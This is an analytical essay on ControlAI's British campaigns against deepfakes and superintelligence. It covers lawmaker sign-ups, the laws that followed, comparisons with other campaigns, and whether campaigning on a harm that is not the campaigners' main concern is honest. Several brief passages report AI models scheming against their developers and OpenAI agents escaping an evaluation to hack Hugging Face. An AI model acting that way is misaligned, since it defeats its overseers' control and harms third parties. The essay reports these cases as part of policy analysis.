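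- Developers would have to show that they had used reasonable techniques to stop their models producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users couldn't easily get round these, and that the training data contained nothing illegal.
- Companies that give people access to such models would have to make reasonable efforts to detect and block attempts to make deepfakes.

The developers' duty is the part that matters to an extinction-focused group, because it makes developers prove that a system won't do a certain thing. ControlAI reasons similarly about superintelligence, but thinks no developer could supply the proof.

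The proposal was also popular. In a poll that ControlAI cited, 86% of people in Britain supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed one.

In February the AI researcher Andrew Critch organised an open letter with a shorter list of demands. Its signatories wanted governments to outlaw deepfake child pornography, punish people who create and spread harmful deepfakes, and require developers to prevent misuse of their products. More than 850 people had signed by the 23rd, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). This is the letter Joy Buolamwini signed alongside people who fear extinction.

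A coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes began the same month, and both ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute take credit for it. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the children's charity Plan International and the youth group Encode Justice among the members. Most had no previous connection with AI risk, but they had good reasons to join. Anyone can now copy an actor's face and voice, and Ashley Judd, an actor who supported the campaign, pointed out that nearly all deepfake pornography depicts women and girls.

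By the time the campaign ended in June 2024, 64 British legislators from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures had endorsed a ban on deepfakes across the whole supply chain, according to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*. A motion in the Scottish Parliament supported ControlAI by name, and the group had drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

### What became law

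Much of what ControlAI wanted done about people who make and share deepfakes is now law, at least for sexual images. In 2025 Britain made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, and the United States made publishing one a federal crime. The British statute of April 2026, which followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, added offences aimed at AI tools for making such images. It still falls well short of a general duty on developers to show that people can't use their models to make deepfakes.

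The government does have a broader power. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. By mid-October they had made none. Leahy could fairly count this as a start, because concern about illegal images has given ministers a legal route to AI safety rules, and fear of extinction has not. It's harder to credit ControlAI, since its campaign ended about a year and a half before the Grok scandal broke.

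The government's general approach also conflicts with Leahy's principle. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what ministers were doing about international rules on superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the Foreign Office's answer that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, a government can punish a man who makes a deepfake without acting against the company that built the generator. The approach is even less suited to superintelligence, which extinction-focused groups consider dangerous before anyone uses it.

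### Saying "extinction" to an MP

When ControlAI turned to superintelligence, it wrote a statement for lawmakers to support, with the word "extinction" in the first sentence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls staffers and MPs saying of the draft, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She, the ControlAI adviser who has given most of the British briefings, sometimes believed them. Experts had given Gabriel Alfour much the same advice, but ControlAI kept the word.

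It was careful, however, about how it introduced the subject. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that if she announces that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and she then has to prove it as an adviser with no particular authority. So she hands over the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and its list of signatories. Lawmakers read the names of the scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates signed.

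By this point they usually wonder why people who build AI would sign such a thing. She explains that engineers train these systems without really understanding how they work, and describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public can use them. She relies on other people's authority to start the conversation, an option that campaigners arguing about deepfakes and extinction tend to overlook.

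Unfamiliarity with AI was an obstacle, as well as disbelief in extinction. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A warning about superintelligence won't make much sense to someone with that opinion until they are convinced that AI is powerful.

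Older online harms also came up in these meetings, with mixed effects. Some lawmakers had seen social media turn out badly and wanted to plan ahead this time. Others reasoned that a country unable to remove videos of suicides from the internet had no hope of managing anything more powerful. García Martínez answers that this is why the rules have to come before the technology. Campaigners who want to open with a present harm might still do better with one that governments have had some success in reducing.

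Another lawmaker stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what to do about it, saying that going home "very aware" would solve nothing. She now brings up practical steps much earlier.

### Who signed, and what they signed

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the statement. It had more than 110 supporters by January 2026 and 125 by 5 May. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number at more than 125 in late July, and ControlAI still gave that figure in August, so the published count had hardly changed since May.

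The most detailed account of the campaign is an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza. It isn't independent, because its writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on a draft. The assessment recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. Its figures are still useful, and some are less favorable to ControlAI than its conclusions.

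Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. Among lawmakers who hadn't signed before their meeting, 48.5% signed afterwards. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so at that rate the briefings produced about 80 signatures at most. The other 45 or so came from lawmakers who signed by email or before meeting anyone.

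That fits García Martínez's description of how support grew. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign something that people they trusted had already signed. A deepfake scandal can't easily explain this pattern. But the pattern also means that many of the signatures are weak evidence of how well the extinction argument works on a lawmaker hearing it for the first time.

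Emails from constituents seem to have done much less. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000, which led to five to ten signatures, according to the assessment, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the problem more prominent, so they may have helped her to get meetings. Still, the figures are some evidence against the view that politicians will act only when voters push them.

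It depends on what counts as moving. The statement has three short paragraphs:

- The first reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority.
- The second praises specialised AI for its benefits and warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- The third wants the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

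A lawmaker can support all this without personally predicting that anyone will die or supporting a ban. The assessment classes the statement as a high level of commitment, which seems generous. Rough notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, so a Labour MP who signed was partly asking her party to keep its promise.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on counting peers and devolved legislators as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months. But the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and a wealthy chairman, and most voters already wanted a referendum.

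Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate law from 2005, is a more useful comparison for anyone who wants legislation. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. The Big Ask had 120 to 150 staff, compared with about three at ControlAI working on British lawmakers, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. But it is at least one case in which broad public pressure produced an act of Parliament.

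### From a statement to a bill

ControlAI has since asked its supporters for something harder. Pinsent Masons' report *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the bill that ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round or neutralising the people in charge. Developers could face large fines or prison. The bill would also restrict work leading up to such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

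More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Andy Burnham to back prohibition. Stan notes that the letter also urged him to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. If all of them had already signed the statement, about three quarters of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were willing to go from regulation to prohibition. The proportion would be lower if some were new, as they may have been. Even so, the letter partly answers the criticism that lawmakers had only signed something painless.

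In September the government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI, although it was reportedly "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from backbench MPs very rarely become law without government support. By 30 November Burnham, the prime minister, was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*), so it is hard to attribute the refusal to him finding the subject ridiculous.

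A likelier problem is that ControlAI has mostly talked to people who don't make the decision, and its choice of opening subject won't help much with ministers it doesn't meet. The assessment found records of 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers and peers, and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies.

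### Why 64 and 125 don't settle the argument

It's tempting to put ControlAI's two totals side by side and conclude that extinction works twice as well as deepfakes.

| | Deepfake campaign | Extinction campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2023 to June 2024 | From late 2024 |
| What lawmakers endorsed | A ban, with duties on developers | A warning and a call for binding regulation |
| British supporters after about six months | 64 | About two dozen |
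| Latest British total | 64 | Over 125 |
| British law on the subject | Offences covering users and some tools | None |

Two dozen is an estimate, based on a third of the roughly 70 lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by mid-May 2025. On that estimate, deepfakes brought in supporters more than twice as fast as extinction did over the first six months. The extinction campaign has the higher final total only because it has lasted much longer.

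Neither comparison is fair, though. A ban on deepfakes is more specific than a call for regulation, but almost nobody in Britain opposes it. Between the two campaigns, a general election replaced about half of the House of Commons, and AI improved a great deal while ControlAI was collecting signatures about extinction. The extinction campaign had about three full-time advisers working on British lawmakers, but without a matching number for the deepfake campaign, nobody can compare how many signatures each adviser brought in. For both causes, signatures also fall far short of a law.

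García Martínez and the assessment both describe the extinction campaign as starting with no contacts in Parliament, which is odd because ControlAI had finished its deepfake campaign only months earlier with the support of 64 legislators. Some MPs would have lost their seats in the election, but peers don't stand for election, and the devolved legislatures had no elections that year.

If ControlAI really started from nothing, then the deepfake campaign didn't help the extinction campaign, which counts against using a present harm as a way in. If some of the 64 did help, ControlAI didn't start entirely from nothing, and the deepfake campaign may deserve part of the credit for the 125. Comparing the two lists of names would show how many people are on both.

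### Supporters with other worries

Lawmakers who sign a statement about extinction still have other concerns. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer fronting ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models. When she described success, she mentioned serious investment in British AI before formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. The two aims are compatible, since a country can build ordinary AI and still prohibit superintelligence, but a minister could address the first by announcing a new data centre and do nothing about the second.

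The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025) quotes another supporter of the campaign, a bishop who includes children's mental health among the risks. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argues from his experience of nuclear weapons. Browne (2026) thinks governments should be able to agree on a ban because a technology that nobody controls would strip every state of its sovereignty. In a January debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged ministers to recognise the threat of extinction publicly and illustrated the danger with the film *Ex Machina*.

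American politicians also mix their worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Min, 2026) describes a congressional subcommittee's April 2026 discussion as taking an existential turn. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third feared that a model's moral judgements could stop the armed forces from using lethal force.

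The opening subject therefore seems to matter less than campaigners think. A lawmaker who cares about children will bring them up whether or not the campaigner does. García Martínez partly credits deepfakes for the growing interest in her briefings. They were a marginal subject in 2023, but once people could make sexualised images on a large scale, some parliamentarians began to doubt whether existing law was good enough and wanted to understand more. ControlAI benefited from that interest without running another campaign on deepfakes. Miotti, its founder and chief executive, says it deliberately limits its message to superintelligence, partly to avoid strengthening a general movement against technology.

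ControlAI's attempt to get superintelligence into a government bill used a present harm as its way in, although the briefings hadn't. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a government bill on cyber security. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and would define superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. Sobel's public case for it began with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

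Cyberattacks may be a better way in than deepfakes. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked the company Hugging Face, they caused a present harm by doing something their operators hadn't intended. According to Rough, the British government responded to incidents like this by planning a team to deal with AI agents that go wrong. The team is a modest measure, but a minister who understands why it's needed has already accepted that an AI system can act against its makers' wishes.

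### What laws for children would also cover

Among present harms, harm to children has the strongest claim on lawmakers' attention. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology sector, and 78% of people in Britain wanted safety checks before AI products reach children. The article argues that duties introduced to protect children could also reduce the dangers of the most advanced AI. The size of that effect would depend on the duty.

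Testing is the measure closest to what extinction-focused groups want. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American children's group, compares AI models with car seats, which manufacturers have to test before a child uses one. His organisation supported the original version of a Californian bill, AB 1064, which would have required AI developers to have their products audited for safety. Weiss thinks everyone would benefit if auditors checked broadly for harms a product could cause, and that the benefits would include a lower risk of chemical or biological weapons and of losing control of AI.

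However, an auditor concerned with children would test whether a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself, while one concerned with extinction would test whether the model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself. A child safety law could create the auditors and give them access to the models, and a later law could expand what they test for.

The questions might also need to come earlier. A car seat can't hurt anyone while it is still in the factory, but OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation, so an audit just before release would have come too late.

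Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's use of technology, wants companies to have a duty to design their products safely. She argues that rules about specific harms always lag behind, whereas this duty can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. She points out that adults are vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery too. A duty of safe design is closer to what extinction-focused groups want than a ban on a particular kind of chatbot would be. But companies know how to make a chatbot less flattering, while ControlAI believes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If so, a strict duty of safe design would amount to a ban on superintelligence.

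California's governor saw something similar in AB 1064. He vetoed even the weakened version that reached him because he feared it was broad enough to cause an unintended "total ban" on children using these products. An extinction-focused group might be encouraged by a safety standard that strict, but politicians may be less willing to pass one once they notice how strict it is.

Liability, which was central to Leahy's plan, would carry over only in part from present harms to extinction. If a company has to compensate the family of a child harmed by its chatbot, the same principle could make it pay for a cyberattack by its agents, and the prospect of paying might make it more careful with both. But nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so a developer that weighed only its legal costs would treat extinction as no worse than its own bankruptcy.

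Weiss calls age checks the "linchpin" of most regulation that concerns children, but they would do nothing about extinction, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if all its users were adults. A government that wanted to please parents with little effort could start with age checks, and children's groups would have good reason to welcome them.

Those groups seem comfortable with the alliance so far. Weiss says concern for children has made safety part of the conversation about AI in America, where politicians had mostly been talking about beating China. In July 2026 more than 100 organisations argued that AI companies, not parents, should be responsible for keeping children safe, according to Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026). ControlAI's old argument about the supply chain also places the duty on whoever builds the product.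 ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Baroness Kidron, one of Britain's best-known campaigners for children's online safety, as a supporter.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is more cautious. He is glad that politicians take children's safety seriously, but he worries about a patchwork of laws that each deal with one risk in a different way. He would prefer a single federal system that covered risks to children among others, required companies to be open about their safety practices, and had auditors check whether those practices worked. This would also suit extinction-focused groups better, but it would be harder to pass in the weeks after a child's death, when lawmakers are under pressure to do something quick and specific.

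### What unions want

Job losses worry many people, but unions' demands for AI law have less in common with those of extinction-focused groups. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft bill on AI at work. It would require employers to assess the risks and consult their staff before letting AI make important decisions about them, such as hiring or dismissal. Workers could demand an explanation and have a human reconsider the decision.

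Nearly all of this falls on the employer. It fits the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, and it asks little of the developer. A warehouse operator could comply with every clause while its software supplier was training a superintelligence. A union and PauseAI could both support risk assessments, but the union would want them for AI used at work, and PauseAI for the systems that developers are training.

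Actors, by contrast, object to what a model can produce and not only to how their employers use it. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike won its members the right to refuse to let a studio make a digital copy of them. That agreement doesn't bind a stranger with a downloaded image generator, so actors have a practical reason to want duties on developers as well. This is probably why the union fitted so easily into a campaign about the whole supply chain.

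The alliance also seems to have lasted beyond deepfakes. In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW), which had both joined the deepfake coalition, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, which he later vetoed. Encode Justice, another coalition member, had co-sponsored the bill. SB 1047 would have done little to protect actors from deepfakes. SAG-AFTRA and NOW might have supported it without having worked on deepfakes first, and two endorsements are not many. But they are the clearest sign that a campaign on a present harm can leave extinction-focused groups with allies for work closer to their own cause.

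Unions and safety groups have found it easier to agree on what to oppose than on what to support. In 2025 both fought the plan to stop American states from regulating AI. A union that wanted states to protect workers and a group that wanted them to prevent catastrophe could oppose the same clause without discussing which laws states should pass.

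## Whether it is honest to campaign on a harm that is not the main concern

A campaign against deepfakes can win over unions and MPs while misleading them about what the campaigners want. In early 2026 some people who fear extinction accused ControlAI of misleading the public in this way, and opponents of AI regulation now say much the same about AI safety groups in general. Campaigning on a lesser concern can be honest, but only if the campaigner believes the harm justifies the law she asks for and describes the size of that harm fairly. ControlAI didn't always describe it fairly.

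### The argument on LessWrong

The accusation came up in the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour's essay criticising organisations for avoiding the subject of extinction. Alfour had a stake in the argument. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy and advises ControlAI.

One commenter was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, saying that campaigns on current issues often turn into slightly dishonest scaremongering. Alfour replied that he didn't think ControlAI had misled anyone about deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it had. He said the campaign page greatly exaggerated the problem, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and tried to create a mood instead of making arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mostly wanted to slow AI down.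 He wrote that if there were no risk of extinction, regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good.

Alfour quoted the page's warnings about stolen faces, fraud and sexual images, and pointed out that most people abhor pornography made without someone's consent, whatever they think about extinction. The fuller arguments were in a policy report on the same website. He asked Habryka which words exaggerated the problem, and invited him to argue that the drawbacks of such regulation outweighed its benefits. The exchange became bad-tempered, and another commenter reminded Alfour that his critics were allies.

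Alfour's essay lists the deepfake campaign among several short-lived efforts that ControlAI ran "to get things going funding-wise" before it could afford to concentrate on superintelligence. He wasn't recommending more campaigns like it. Fundraising is a motive Habryka hadn't mentioned, though ControlAI could also have wanted to stop deepfakes.

Habryka was wrong if he meant that ControlAI had no arguments at all. In *Combatting deepfakes*, a policy paper for ControlAI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) describe calls that faked Joe Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting, and more than 30 New Jersey schoolgirls whose classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. They also answer objections about free speech and about watermarks, the hidden signals that can mark an image as AI-made. They don't estimate how much their rules would burden people who use image generators innocently.

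His suspicion about the purpose has more support. Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to offer these generators only through accounts that they could monitor and cut off, and wanted firms that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Both rules would also help control advanced AI in general. But they also gave a reason that applies only to deepfakes, which is that nobody can take back a generator once people have downloaded it. Because the rules would serve both purposes, we can't tell from the proposal which one mattered more to them.

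### Up 400% and up 3,000%

ControlAI told the public that deepfake sexual content had increased by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. The Future of Life Institute repeated both figures.

Miotti and Wasil took the first from Home Security Heroes, a website about protecting people from identity fraud. *Generative AI fueling spread of deepfake pornography across the internet* (Hurst, 2023) reported that the site's analysts counted 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, a 550% increase on 2019, and classed 98% of them as pornography. FactCheckNI, which checks politicians' claims in Northern Ireland, confirmed in 2026 that members of the Assembly had quoted these findings correctly. But the 2019 count of 14,678 came from a different company, so some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

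An increase of over 400% in one year doesn't fit those totals well. If the number of videos online had more than quintupled since 2022, there would have been at most about 19,000 that year, hardly more than in 2019. The claim makes more sense if it refers to new videos made each year, but ControlAI didn't say whether it does.

An independent researcher found a much lower growth rate. According to WIRED (2023), the researcher counted 73,000 uploads to 35 websites in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023, a pace at which the number would roughly double in a year. The same researcher found at least 244,625 uploads over seven years, far more than the 95,820 videos Home Security Heroes had counted, though some of the uploads may have been duplicates. ControlAI could have quoted that total and made sexual deepfakes sound like a larger problem without using a doubtful growth rate. Biometric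 Update notes in an article on Ofcom's research that accurate numbers are hard to find.

The fraud figure matches its source but describes something narrower. Onfido (2023), a company that verifies people's identities online, found 31 times as many deepfakes in its checks as a year earlier. It announced this alongside a new fraud-detection laboratory, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Which?'s *Scam alert* more carefully calls these attempts at identity fraud. Many of them presumably failed, and the figure doesn't cover someone who clones a voice to ask a grandmother for money.

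Deepfakes were also growing from a very low level. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a rise in their share of American identity fraud from 0.2% to 2.6%. That is a thirteenfold increase, but other methods still accounted for more than 97% of the fraud. A reader who sees only "3000%" can't tell whether deepfakes make up 2.6% of identity fraud or most of it.

ControlAI was right that deepfake fraud was rising. Digital Watch's *Deepfake and AI fraud surges despite stable identity-fraud rates* (2025) reports later figures from another verification firm, which show sophisticated fraud, much of it using AI, rising by 180% while overall identity fraud fell slightly. But "cherry-picked" still seems a reasonable description of ControlAI's two statistics, because it presented the most dramatic growth rates without the totals needed to put them in proportion.

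### Four tests of an honest campaign

Habryka's complaint combines several questions that can have different answers:

- Is each factual claim true?
- Does the campaign give a fair idea of how large the harm is?
- Does the campaigner believe the harm deserves the law she is demanding?
- Does she disclose her main motive?

Most of ControlAI's claims about deepfakes hold up. The campaign page warned that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake from one photograph, and Home Security Heroes had found that making a minute of fake pornography from a single clear picture took less than 25 minutes and cost nothing. The campaign's claims about the size of the harm are weaker, because of the two growth rates.

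Habryka and Alfour mainly disagreed about whether ControlAI believed that deepfakes deserved such a strict law. People often support a law for several reasons, and Leahy could sincerely want to protect women from fake pornography while also hoping to establish a principle about AI developers. But if a campaigner tells an MP that deepfakes justify making developers liable, while privately thinking that only the danger of extinction could justify it, she is giving the MP a reason that she rejects herself. Alfour's offer to debate the costs suggests that he didn't think he was doing this.

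ControlAI was inconsistent about disclosing that its motive was preventing extinction. At the time, Leahy explained his reasoning to TIME, in an article with a headline about AI killing everyone. But ControlAI's campaign text doesn't mention extinction, and Miotti and Wasil's paper mentions it only in the titles of works in its reference list. A journalist could have found out the motive in ten minutes, but someone who signed a petition after seeing the campaign page probably never did.

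Child safety is an easier subject to campaign on honestly, because the worst cases are well documented and campaigners don't need to exaggerate them. But statistics can still mislead. SWGfL's *Ofcom Releases Deepfake Data* reports that half of children aged 8 to 15 had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, uses "deepfake" for any image, video, text or audio made with AI, so the figure includes a lot of harmless material. Among adults who had seen a deepfake, 14% had seen sexual content, which is about 6% of all adults. A leaflet that put "half of all children" beside a story about sexual abuse would mislead and frighten parents, even though the figure is accurate.

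A campaigner who fears extinction can easily believe that a company should test whether its chatbot encourages suicide before letting children use it. She is much less likely to think that harm to children, on its own, justifies a worldwide halt to advanced AI. If she asks parents to support a halt, she should tell them that she wants it because she fears extinction.

Jobs are harder because researchers disagree about how much damage AI has done:

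- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement".
- The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
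- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings differ partly because the researchers studied different countries and measured different things. A campaigner could honestly write that AI seems to be making it harder for young people to start out in some occupations. The claim "AI is taking your children's jobs" goes further than the evidence. Many readers would also take the Stanford figure to mean that one young worker in five had been dismissed. A campaigner could honestly warn of future mass unemployment if she called it a forecast.

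A pause wouldn't affect today's models, so a campaigner who wants one to protect workers must be thinking mainly of later models. Many people in extinction-focused groups expect those models to replace most workers, and they could honestly say so. They would find it harder to claim honestly that today's job losses are why they want a treaty.

### Is silence about extinction worse?

Alfour thinks dishonesty is more common among people who avoid the subject of extinction. He wrote that many people would consider it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work for an AI policy organisation, and not make that belief abundantly clear. He argued, for example, that if staff at Britain's AI Security Institute mainly care about extinction, it is wrong for their report on trends in AI to leave extinction out.

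The deepfake campaign doesn't meet this standard either. Alfour comes close to admitting this in his essay, where he treats ControlAI's early work as part of the same habit of avoidance he now criticises in others.

He expects his critics to answer as consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. Suppose an official believes that her tests of AI models will prevent a disaster if ministers keep funding them, but that ministers would stop listening if she mentioned extinction. A consequentialist could conclude that she should keep quiet about extinction, because speaking frankly would make everyone less safe.

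The official also has a defence that doesn't depend on results. Leaving something out isn't the same as lying, and few people expect a government report to list its authors' private fears. This defence is weaker for a campaign group, which chooses its own subject and asks strangers to trust its reasons.

Consequentialists have their own reasons to avoid concealment. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion warned that deception "often backfires in unexpected ways", and a campaigner can't easily hide her real priorities once she has written about them online. Alfour adds that lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement even though it was about extinction. That doesn't help the official much, because she needs ministers to keep funding something, and a signature isn't enough.

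### What opponents make of it

Opponents of AI regulation have their own explanation for why campaigners who mainly fear one harm campaign on another. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the work of Sacks's source, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who lists hundreds of organisations and traces over $1 billion to a few donors. The donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

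Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what effect the donors' money had. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's funding organisation, answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about.

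Adelstein's point makes it hard to believe that donors planted the public's fears. It is less helpful to a group that takes those donors' money and campaigns on jobs, because Sacks could accuse the group of exploiting a fear it doesn't share.

The attacks grew louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks claimed that effective altruists planned to place "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company to censor it, and concluded that "their agenda is not our safety". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made the same comparison with the teams that used to moderate social media. It also criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for its chief executive's views on open borders. Advocates of a single cause warn about this sort of damage. The following month, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026),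 in the *Stanford Review*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, the group for which Alex McCoy organises, of astroturfing, or passing off a professional campaign as a spontaneous popular one. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group, whose website doesn't name them. It also alleges that the wider network of groups funded by effective altruists "isn't primarily concerned with keeping children safe online" and really wants to control what AI systems are allowed to say.

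The allegation about the founders is specific, and if it is accurate, Humans First could address it by naming them on its website. The Dossier doesn't support the claim about censorship with any example of Humans First trying to restrict political speech. It also accepts that Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, may have reached their doubts about AI on their own, and an alliance of people who already hold a view is not fake even if someone else's donors paid for its meetings.

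In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) responds to the attacks of that September. He agrees that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he thinks industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusations, and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated.

A group wouldn't escape Sacks's criticism by talking only about extinction, because he had already called warnings of "Godlike" AI propaganda. But the accusation about children can only hurt a group that campaigns on children's safety, and it hurts more if the group has kept quiet about its larger worry.

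### Putting the motive on the leaflet

A campaigner could avoid much of this with two sentences at the bottom of a leaflet about deepfakes: "Our biggest worry is that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. We would want this law even if that danger didn't exist." If she can't honestly write the second sentence, she should ask for a different law or give a different reason.

The first sentence might put off some partners, though nobody has measured how many. A women's charity with cautious trustees may not want its name beside a prediction that everyone could die. People like the London marcher who thought talk of doom was free advertising for AI companies might also refuse to join.

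Some signs suggest that the loss would be bearable. SAG-AFTRA remained an ally after the deepfake campaign, so learning what its partners feared most evidently didn't drive it away. The commenter who questioned ControlAI's results looked up five MPs who had signed its statement on extinction. For four of them, the commenter found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, Grok's sexualised images or data centres. The commenter meant this as a criticism of ControlAI, but it also suggests that the word "extinction" needn't put off politicians with other worries.

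Disclosure wouldn't have improved ControlAI's statistics, and hostile writers would probably quote it as a confession, as they can already do with PauseAI UK's "stepping stone" remark. Whether partners find out before or after joining matters more. A charity that reads the disclosure beforehand can decline politely, but if it learns its partner's main motive from The Dossier halfway through a campaign, it has to explain to its members why it didn't know.
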